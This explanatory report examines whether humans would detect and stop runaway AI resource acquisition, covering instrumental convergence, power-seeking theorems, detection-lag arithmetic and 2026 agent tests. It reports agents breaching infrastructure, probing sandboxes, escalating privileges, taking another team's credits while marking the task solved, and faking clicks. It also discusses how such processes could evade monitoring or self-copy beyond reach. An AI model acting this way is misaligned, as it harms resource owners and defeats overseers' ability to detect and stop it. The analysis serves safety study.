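# Whether people would detect and stop runaway AI resource acquisition in time

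## What is the runaway scenario, and what does the reply "someone would notice" claim?

The runaway scenario is a family of thought experiments in which an AI with a harmless-looking goal keeps taking resources until little remains for anyone else. It centres on a runaway process, which is an automated process whose use of resources keeps growing past what its operators intended, without a limit of its own. Resource acquisition means gaining any of these resources, which may be computing power, money, access rights (accounts, passwords, permissions), energy or materials. Researchers and philosophers have told versions of the story for decades. A common reply is that someone would notice and switch the AI off.

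### The paperclip story and an older one about mathematics

The best-known version of the runaway scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is about superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first uses paperclips to illustrate how strange a machine's motives could be. A superintelligence might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and could resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. He later describes an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

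Bostrom used the scenario to argue that intelligence does not bring decent motives with it, so designers have to get the motives right at the outset. He did not describe how the machine pays for its first tonne of steel, or who is watching. He also thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could block attempts at interference. He never argued that nobody would notice the paperclip factories, but supposed that the machine would be too powerful to stop even if people did.

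It is a little unclear who told the story first. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom, while the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits a mailing list post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. According to the second page, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a different lesson, in which people give the machine some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to them. This report later covers the dispute over whether the story clarifies the risk or misleads people about it.

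In an older story, a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, turns the Earth into computers to get more computing power. In the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, it uses up all the matter in the solar system and exterminates humanity along the way. The page names Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as a possible source of the idea. The evidence for that is a recollection by Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, whom Muehlhauser quotes in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*. Drexler remembered a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky said that a machine built to play perfect chess might turn everything in the universe into computers as a step towards that goal.

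In the mathematical and chess versions, the AI seeks resources only as a means to its goal. The paperclip version makes this harder to see because paperclips themselves require metal, whereas a proof is a string of symbols and a chess game requires almost no matter.

### Why very different goals might favour the same means

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned this observation into a general argument that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. His running example is a chess robot. In a talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers took great care, such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal.

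Suppose a robot always picks the action it expects to win the most chess games. More computing power would improve its play, money would buy chess books and tutors, and it can't win if it is unplugged. Because its goal counts only chess games, the goal includes no penalty for theft or injury. Omohundro argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot therefore has a reason to acquire computers and money, by burglary if that works best, and to keep anyone from unplugging it. He called such tendencies drives and claimed that they will operate unless something explicitly contradicts them. That leaves room for designers to counter them, and his own remedy was to build human values into the goal.

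Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He attached limits that retellings often omit. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and the same may hold for an agent among competitors of similar power. Some goals also give reasons against gaining resources, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

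People disagree about how much the thesis establishes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that are often made together: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. Only the third claim supports the runaway stories, and Thorstad argues that neither the leading informal argument for it nor the mathematical theorems he examines establish it, though he does not claim to have shown it false. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues similarly that a general reason to stay switched on leads to catastrophic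 resistance to shutdown only with substantial further assumptions.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis, assuming that an agent's desires are picked at random. He found a bias towards preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance, but these results only partly support the thesis as a whole. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) makes the more basic objection that the chess robot is a bad example, because a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the program's own search space and the program therefore has no use for a bank.

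People who reply "someone would notice" accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine has begun to take more than it should. Their claim is about what happens next, so it does not depend on who is right here.

### Systems that stop and systems that do not

The runaway scenario depends largely on whether a system's task can be finished. An open-ended optimiser always seeks more of some quantity, so its task never ends, while a satisficer stops once a result is good enough. A program that buys paperclips for an office is a satisficer if it orders a box whenever the drawer holds fewer than 200 clips and otherwise does nothing. It is an open-ended optimiser if its instruction is to own as many clips as it can, because no order would complete that task.

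A modest target may not be enough to turn a maximiser into a satisficer, as a footnote in Bostrom's 2012 paper explains. In its example, a machine has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips and maximises the expected value of its results. Once it has made the 32 clips, it cannot be quite certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or one clip may be out of specification. If the chance of an error is 1% and each inspection removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the chance falls to 0.1%, then to 0.01%, but never reaches zero. Each inspection is worth less than the one before but still worth something, so the machine keeps testing to become more certain, and keeps acquiring resources for more tests. A satisficer with the same target would stop at a 99% chance of success.

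Bostrom's example works only if, as he states, further checks have no relevant downside and the machine has nothing better to do. A small penalty for each check would make the machine stop checking after a few rounds. A satisficer's stopping rule also has a gap, because it sets when the work ends but doesn't limit what the system may do before then. Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. Until the coffee arrives, the robot has a reason to disable its own off switch. A present-day AI agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps, may not fit either idealisation.

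### The reply in its strongest form

The reply "someone would notice" is much stronger when it rests on the losses that resource acquisition causes than when it rests on faith that somebody is paying attention. Computing power, electricity, steel and money belong to someone, so a process that takes a great deal of any of them leaves somebody with a larger bill, a slower service, an empty warehouse or a missing balance. That person could object simply because of the loss, without knowing anything about AI or caring about humanity.

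Scale also supports the reply. A process that begins on one computer cannot use up a continent's electricity without first using up a building's and then a town's. As it grows, it affects more owners, and each owner loses more and has more reason to investigate. Different resources also leave different traces. Rented servers appear on invoices, stolen money in bank records, misused access rights in login records, energy on meters, and materials in orders and deliveries. To go unnoticed, a process would have to hide all of these traces at once. Finally, whoever pays for the resources can usually stop paying, and people can close an account or cut a supply line without understanding the machine's goal.

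This is a serious argument, and for most automated processes it is plainly a good one. It is also several claims, and the conclusion follows only if all of them hold:

1. The process leaves a trace that people could find.
2. Someone sees the trace.
3. Someone understands it, at least well enough to know that the process is doing something unwanted.
4. Someone with the authority to stop the process decides to do so.
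5. The stop works.

In the last of these claims, an interruption "works" only if it ends the process everywhere it runs, so an alert or an order to stop does not count. Omohundro disputed this claim in his answer to "We can always unplug it!" He argued that a system with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to spread copies of itself across different places, so that losing one matters less. Bostrom rules out the same claim by assuming a superintelligence that can block interference.

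The chain also has to be quick enough. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that machines could escape human control without surpassing human intelligence, because they act faster than people do. People may understand what a machine has done only long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. Wiener recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes back.

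Wiener's worry can be written as an inequality. Call the moment after which stopping the process no longer prevents the catastrophe the point of no return, and let *T* be the time from the start of the unwanted behaviour to that moment. Then the reply requires

time to see + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < *T*.

The detection lag is the time from the start of the unwanted behaviour to the moment a responsible person understands what is happening. It consists of the time to see, which includes any wait for a trace to appear, and the time to understand. The rest of *T* is the response window, in which people must both decide what to do and stop the behaviour. If the detection lag is longer than *T*, there is no response window, and even a perfect off switch would not help.

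### One broken link

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its online advertising, and the agent begins to rent far more servers than the job needs. An accountant sees the extra machines on the invoice the same day. The agent's reports also show record numbers of clicks, so the accountant concludes that the campaign is doing well and approves the payment. But the agent is generating the clicks itself. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The manager has full authority to stop the agent and could shut down the servers at the press of a button, but nobody intervenes because nobody understands what the invoice shows.

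Suppose every link holds, but after ten days the agent will have copied itself to machines that the company neither pays for nor controls. The invoice arrives on day six. An engineer needs two days to work out what it means, the manager takes one day to decide, and closing all the accounts takes two more, for a total of eleven days. The detection lag is eight days, which leaves a response window of two, but the company needs three. It acts too late even though no one was careless. Daily invoices would have cut the total to six days, leaving four to spare. A sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from outside systems, might also have given the company enough time if it had delayed the copying.

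An argument that depends on several claims in a row is weaker than it seems. If each of the five claims holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones have held, all five hold together only about 59% of the time. A defender of the reply can fairly answer that there are many payers, and the five claims could hold for any of them. With two independent payers, all five would hold for at least one payer about 83% of the time. But this is enough only if one payer can stop the whole process. When the process is spread over many accounts, each payer can cut off only the part they pay for, so the spread that gives more people a chance to notice the process also makes it harder to stop.

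If all five claims hold in time, people stop the process before the point of no return, but catastrophe does not necessarily follow if one of them fails. The process may crash, finish its task, reach a spending limit, or have no way to cause anything worse than a large bill, in which case there was never a point of no return. For example, if the advertising agent keeps renting servers until the company's credit runs out, the chain has failed completely, but the company is left only with a debt. Some failures may even help by serving as warning shots, which are limited, visible failures that could prompt people to act before a larger one.

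## Do deployed AI systems behave like open-ended optimisers?

How long people have to notice a runaway process depends partly on whether it stops once its job is done. Slow detection does little harm if the process stops, but if it can always use more servers, the problem grows with each day of delay. Most AI agents in use today appear to finish their tasks and stop. In tests and incidents from 2026, though, some agents took money, computing power or access rights against their instructions, especially when they could not finish a task by permitted means. This is a real failure, but so far it does not look like open-ended optimisation.

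### Tasks with an end

People usually give AI agents tasks that have an end, such as fixing a bug or answering a customer, and set limits on time and money. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models as agents on realistic computing jobs and capped each run at 160 messages and 30 minutes of work. When the agents could reach the goal by permitted means, they completed the task in 98.9% of valid runs. An agent that has completed its task usually has no further use for resources.

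However, an agent that hits its time limit stops because another program cuts it off. It might otherwise have continued, so the limit does not make it a satisficer. This matters when an agent can change its own limits, as in two of the jobs in *Instrumental Choices*, where agents had access to the controls for an approaching shutdown.

Eric Drexler has suggested that superintelligence might arrive as a large collection of narrow, bounded services, each with its own task, with no need for a single general agent. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services. One service might translate documents and another design circuits, both better than any human expert, and neither would have a reason to gather more resources than its task required.

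The main objection to this picture is that agents are more commercially attractive, because an agent that carries out a whole plan replaces more human labour than a tool that performs one step. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks it likely that people will choose to build increasingly agentic systems because of how much money such systems could save or earn. If he is right, people could still choose to build bounded services, but they would have a financial incentive not to.

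### Does training on a reward produce a system that wants reward?

Many accounts of runaway AI assume that a system trained to earn reward will seek as much reward as possible. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, rejected this assumption in his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores what a model does and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The trained model has whatever habits earned high scores, but it does not necessarily pursue the score itself.

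Thorstad recounts an experiment that fits this view. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The reward had been for opening chests, so the agent was not maximising reward. But this is not reassuring, because hoarding keys looks more like open-ended optimisation than opening chests does. In another of his examples, an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful chopped as fast as it could in new places until it had deforested them.

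Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that a language model would know better. He asked GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it said no and explained why. This is good evidence that the model understood the moral point, but weaker evidence of what an agent built on such a model would do after several hours of failed attempts at a task, since answering a question in conversation doesn't require the model to give up any progress on a task.

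Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, reach a related conclusion about training by a more general route. They examine the belief that training yields a model that fully satisfies its objective. Developers usually state an objective as a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. On the situations a model will meet in real use, its shortfall from perfection has three parts:

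trained model's loss − lowest possible loss = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings. Estimation error arises because the model learns from a limited and imperfect sample of the world. Approximation error arises because a model of finite size cannot represent the ideal solution. None of the three can be negative, so the belief holds only if all are zero, and in practice all three are above zero.

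Maier and colleagues argue against concluding from this that runaway optimisers are unlikely. They appeal to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of what people want tends to stop tracking it when someone optimises hard for the measure. A small gap between the intended goal and the learned behaviour may be harmless at first but do great harm as optimisation gets stronger. Because nobody can tell in advance where that change will come, they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. However, their argument for loss of control also assumes instrumental convergence, so it cannot count as independent support for that assumption.

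Turner's point therefore rules out one way training could produce an open-ended optimiser, which is by teaching the system to pursue its own reward as a goal. Experiments are needed to find out what other habits training instils.

### When a bounded task never ends

Developers value persistence because a model that gives up early is of little use on hard problems. OpenAI examined the drawbacks of persistence in a 2026 technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to develop working attacks on flawed software. Each of its 898 tasks has a definite end, but 198 of them had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations, and some may be impossible.

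The agents rarely gave up. As they kept working, they turned more often to methods outside the rules, and some found an improvised message board where agents were trading help. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board.

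These agents had a rule to stop when they found the answer, but that rule never applies to a task with no answer. An agent given an impossible task keeps working because it never succeeds, much as Bostrom's machine, which has to make 32 paperclips, keeps working because it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. In both cases, a modest goal leads to a search with no natural end. A second rule, to stop and report failure once the permitted methods have run out, would cover impossible tasks.

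Impossible tasks also occur in ordinary office work. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access to fetch the files. The agent tried to break into a server that supplied software packages so it could reach the internet from there, but failed.

In some cases, training rewarded this kind of behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a specified update time on a local social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to gain the same rights over the whole machine, and changed the time. It received a positive reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such probing became more frequent during one of the training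 runs for the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face activity.

OpenAI gathered this evidence from its own records after the event, when it knew what to look for. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, and OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier. Its figures concern agents that sought access to finish a task, and do not show any that kept gathering access afterwards. The agents came close to open-ended optimisers in one respect, as they kept trying after they failed.

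### What the power-seeking theorems prove and assume

Instrumental convergence implies that capable agents with many different goals would tend to act this way, so fixing badly designed training tasks might not be enough to prevent it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed what they describe as the first formal theory of this tendency.

They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states and of moves between them. Each state carries a reward, later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and an optimal agent takes the route with the highest total. An agent has more power in a state if it could do well from there under many different rewards. In the notation that Thorstad uses to restate the theory, the power of a state *s* is

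power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent could earn from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which is excluded because power concerns the future. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that weights each step relative to the one before it, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without bound for very patient agents.

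The proof works by counting, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or keep running and then settle in any one of three other states. These four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. A very patient agent would therefore avoid shutdown in the other 18, whatever the states represent.

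Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two choices lead to separate parts of the world, and the options after one include a copy of all the options after the other, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the other. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state that leads only to itself, so relatively few rearrangements favour it. An informal post on the same results, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes them as a regularity in optimal action across different goals.

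The theorems assume a finite world, an agent that finds the best course of action without error, and rewards that attach to states and add up over time. Because they treat every rearrangement of the rewards alike, they don't show which rewards a real training process would instil. They also don't establish that AI systems would acquire resources in a runaway way. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

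Thorstad objects to the counting by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing more harmful than count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three, the highest reward falls inside Dreamland in 97% of arrangements. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. If that prediction is sound, engineers have an easy way to make agents safe. If it is not, because a clever agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and it is unclear why it matters that shutdown is only one state.

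Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has. In the six arrangements where shutdown has the highest reward, the agent shuts down, and the other 18 do not affect what it does. They matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead, which he finds hard to assess. Training does not pick goals at random. It may push a model towards accepting shutdown or, as in OpenAI's training run, towards probing its surroundings, and we cannot tell which by counting arrangements.

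### What Gallow and Tarsney leave standing

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but he tests whether an agent with *n* acts to choose from has a greater than 1 in *n* chance of choosing a particular kind of act. He found a bias towards acts that leave the agent more choices later, which partly agrees with Turner and colleagues. He found no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resource acquisition. Keeping choices open may sometimes involve taking resources, but in other decisions an agent can do one without the other.

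Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop for extra computing power on the way. Some people answer that a superintelligence could gather resources at very little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent does not want, so this answer assumes knowledge of the agent's desires, and the argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

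In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute one of the biases that he accepts. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, even less of Bostrom's list is justified.

Tarsney defends more of the thesis. He treats each choice as giving an agent access to a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set. He then considers an agent with random preferences, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance and no pattern of preferences is ruled out. If one choice offers everything another offers and more, such an agent is more likely than not to take it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it.

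Money, energy and computing power help with nearly any goal, so they come close to expanding an agent's options in every direction. Tarsney thinks this gives some support to the claim that agents will seek resources, although he admits that it involves a lot of idealisation. His result does not contradict Gallow's, because the agent in these idealised cases gains power without giving anything up. Real choices nearly always close off some options while opening others.

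Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one such an agent will prefer. For example, an agent facing ten possible outcomes might have two options, Veto and Boost. Veto lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Boost lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally should choose Veto, because Boost would leave about an 8% chance of that outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the others should choose Boost, because Veto would give it only an 11% chance of success. Neither option is more powerful for every agent, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

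The difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. By contrast, Tarsney thinks people may learn little from convergence about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things.

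The theory gives the most reason to expect power-seeking from systems that could overcome anyone who noticed them. It gives much less reason to expect it from the agents companies run now, which depend on other people's servers and budgets and cannot gain anything close to absolute power.

Several gaps remain between the theory and any real system. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, its average satisfaction weighted by probability, but he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave this way. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or assume that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. For example, if a group of friends will each accept whatever pizza toppings anyone else suggests, they all have absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give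 way.

### What agents do in realistic tests

*Instrumental Choices* gives more direct evidence of how present-day agents behave. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven computing tasks, each with an official way to reach the goal and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale back services and request an extension, or it can take another team's credits without the finance department's required approval. In another, it can submit a job to a cluster of processors through an account with higher privileges than its own. The shortcuts include small acts of resource acquisition, involving money, computing power and access rights.

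The team ran each job under eight conditions, three times for each of the ten models, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program scored most runs by checking the final state of the computer, so the results do not depend on what a model wrote about its own motives. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table shows how many of these runs occurred under each condition. Some of the counts are calculated from differences in percentage points reported by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues.

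| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes with existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 17 | 8.1% |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 | 0.5% |
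| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Not all of the 86 cases behind the 5.1% were disobedience, since the rules permitted the shortcut in 18 and were vague in another 14. Blocking the official route had the clearest effect, raising the rate about ninefold. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it far more often if it helped with the task. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from instrumental reasoning, and it fits OpenAI's finding that agents were most likely to leave the intended path when they had no other way to finish.

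Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86 cases and took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of theirs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the cases. With so few models and jobs, these figures are weak evidence about any developer's models in general, but they do show that giving a capable model a goal does not inevitably lead to this behaviour.

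Two runs are especially useful for distinguishing rule-breaking from open-ended optimisation. In the cloud-credit job, with the official route blocked, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 both tried the permitted steps and were left 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from the other team and recorded the problem as solved. It broke the rule but took only what it needed, whereas an open-ended optimiser would have had a reason to take the other team's remaining credits too.

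A small follow-up tested three simple ways to discourage shortcuts. The team ran the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts and blocked the official route each time. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each measure cut this to 4 of 18: a general reminder to report obstacles and not break policy, a specific statement of what the rules forbade, and an approved way to report that the job was blocked, which counted as completing it. With the reporting option, the agents completed the job by reporting the block in 14 of 18 runs.

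Gemini 3.1 Pro improved much more than Gemini 3 Flash, which still took the shortcut in three or four of nine runs under each measure. Most of the remaining shortcuts came from the cloud-credit job, where a transfer solved the problem at once. Some agents acknowledged the rule before they broke it. With 18 runs per condition, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but agents took the shortcut less often under all three measures.

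Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. They relied on AI models to review the 86 cases, of which 83 appeared to be real shortcuts towards the assigned task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first. But the tests were short and simplified, with no live users, no lasting memory between sessions and no cooperation among agents. A tendency to gather resources over weeks would not show up in half an hour. Some models may also have behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested, although the researchers found only 11 clear signs of this in all 1,680 runs.

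Researchers have also looked for the same behaviour in less ordinary settings. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class that test as narrow, only moderately realistic, and a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do. A model that can acquire resources when a prompt pushes it to may never choose to in normal use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite Hopman and colleagues (2026), who found that agents rarely schemed in realistic situations, but that snippets of text encouraging them to act independently could change the results considerably.

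### The same model with and without its production software

An agent's behaviour also depends on its harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools, and on its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any task. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The company reports that this propensity can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of ChatGPT, its public chatbot.

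Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI gives a similar figure for Codex, its coding agent, from experiments it describes as preliminary. The system prompts in Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With these prompts, the propensity could fall to less than 1% of its level under the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

This is the best evidence so far that a deployed system can behave very differently from the bare model inside it. It also counts against treating the Hugging Face incident as representative of how customers' agents behave. Whether a system behaves like an open-ended optimiser depends partly on its instructions and tools, so the answer can differ between deployments of the same model.

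OpenAI wrote, however, that the propensity "can drop" by this much, which may describe the best result and not the average. The company was also measuring its own products after a serious incident. Readers also cannot tell from a ratio how often the behaviour still occurs. If agents with the lighter prompts compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs, a 100-fold fall would leave one run in a thousand, and a company that ran a million such tasks would still have about a thousand compromises.

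In the Gemini follow-up, a reminder reduced shortcuts by a factor of about three. This does not conflict with OpenAI's result, because the models, tasks and prompts were all different and OpenAI changed the harness as well as the instructions. Together, the two results suggest that good instructions help a great deal, but that the size of the benefit varies widely.

The protection is also missing in some places where it would be most useful. OpenAI acknowledges that training and evaluation often run without the safeguards that customers' systems have, partly because testing a model's full abilities requires switching some of them off. Every new model passes through these stages before the public can use it, so a developer's least restrained agents may be running its newest model. A harness also restrains only the copies of a model that run inside it. Developers who build their own software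 around a model can write their own system prompt, and an agent that copied itself to an outside machine could run without the production instructions.

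## How much time would people have to react?

If an AI agent began to gather resources without limit, the time people had to stop it would depend mainly on how fast it grew. For steady growth, a short formula gives a response window of a few hours to more than two years, depending on the growth rate. Nobody has measured the right rate, because no AI agent is known to have kept growing this way for long.

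### The window under steady growth

Suppose a process doubles its computing power every *d* days. A responsible person understands what is happening when the process reaches a detection level θ, and the point of no return comes when it reaches a catastrophic level *C*. At a time *t* after detection, the process holds

θ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *t* gives

response window = *d* × log₂(*C*/θ).

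The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the process reaches the catastrophic level. If people detect the process at 1% of that level, it still has to grow a hundredfold. Six doublings multiply it by 64 and seven by 128, so growing a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings. The table shows how much time this leaves to react, and how that time changes if monitoring becomes a hundred times more sensitive.

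| Doubling time | Window if detected at 1% of *C* | Window if detected at 0.01% of *C* |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 6.6 hours | 13.3 hours |
| One week | 46 days | 93 days |
| Four months | 27 months | 53 months |

The better monitoring adds 6.6 doublings of warning in every row. That is more than two years if the process doubles every four months, but less than a working day if it doubles every hour. To get a week's notice of a process that doubles hourly, people would have to detect it 168 doublings early, when it held less than one part in 10⁵⁰ of the catastrophic level. No monitoring could do that, because even a single chip is a far larger share of that level.

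Slowing the growth helps much more, because the window lengthens in proportion to *d*. If a cloud provider let each account add only ten machines a day, the number of machines would grow linearly instead of doubling, at least until the process opened more accounts.

People may detect the problem only at a level well above the one at which a meter first shows it. If an engineer needs two days to work out what an odd reading means, a process that doubles weekly uses up two of the 46 days available. A process that doubles hourly passes the point of no return long before the engineer finishes. Only an automatic stop could work at that speed, and the fastest computer worms and trading failures have grown even faster.

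The value of *C*, the computing power a catastrophe would require, is also unknown. If it is a hundred times higher than people assume, they gain another 6.6 doublings, the same as from a hundredfold improvement in monitoring. The value of *C* therefore matters a good deal for slow processes but hardly at all for fast ones.

### Jumps, and the limits on physical growth

The formula assumes smooth growth, but seizing an existing cluster of computers causes a sudden jump. A process running on 240 chips that obtained administrator rights over a 5,000-chip cluster would grow about twentyfold in the time it takes to log in. If the jump carries it from below θ to above *C*, the response window is zero, however closely people monitor computing use. They might still detect a stolen password first, because the process has to gain access before it can use the machines.

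Physical growth, by contrast, is slow, which is a problem for a runaway process. Rough arithmetic shows how much computing power a process could gain before it stood out. The largest AI data centres draw around a gigawatt of power. A recent rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so with cooling and other equipment each chip accounts for perhaps two kilowatts, and a gigawatt site can run about 500,000 chips. Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is an entire site of this size. One per cent of it is 5,000 chips, which draw as much electricity as about 8,000 American homes. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, they would cost $480,000 a day, a new charge that most customers would query.

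Smaller amounts could pass for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, reports how much its researchers use coding agents each day, valued at list prices. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 a day. The 90th percentile was $23,000, about twice as much as in September. At the assumed price, $23,000 a day would rent roughly 240 chips, or 0.05% of the site. Judged only by its bill, a process of this size that had doubled within a month would have looked like another heavy user. It would need 11 more doublings to take up the whole site, which would take 11 months if it kept doubling monthly, or 11 hours if it started doubling hourly.

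Power meters are less useful for detecting stolen computing power than for detecting newly bought chips. A busy chip draws about the same power whoever is using it, so a process that takes over working chips barely changes the reading, though people whose computing jobs slow down have a reason to complain. If the process takes over idle chips instead, the reading rises but nobody's job slows down.

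Once a process needs more machines than already exist, it has to wait for other people's factories to make them. A few manufacturers make nearly all advanced AI chips, a new chip plant takes years to build, and a new data centre may wait years for a grid connection. Somebody also has to pay for the chips and the construction. Under these conditions, no process could double its number of machines every week, however intelligent it was, unless it found a much faster way to build them.

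How much time people would have therefore depends on whether a catastrophe would require more infrastructure than already exists. Turning the Earth into paperclips would require mines, furnaces and factories on a scale that does not exist, and people would see them being built. But if an AI could do irreversible harm with the data centres now running, the slow pace of construction would offer no protection.

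### The dispute over sudden and gradual takeoff

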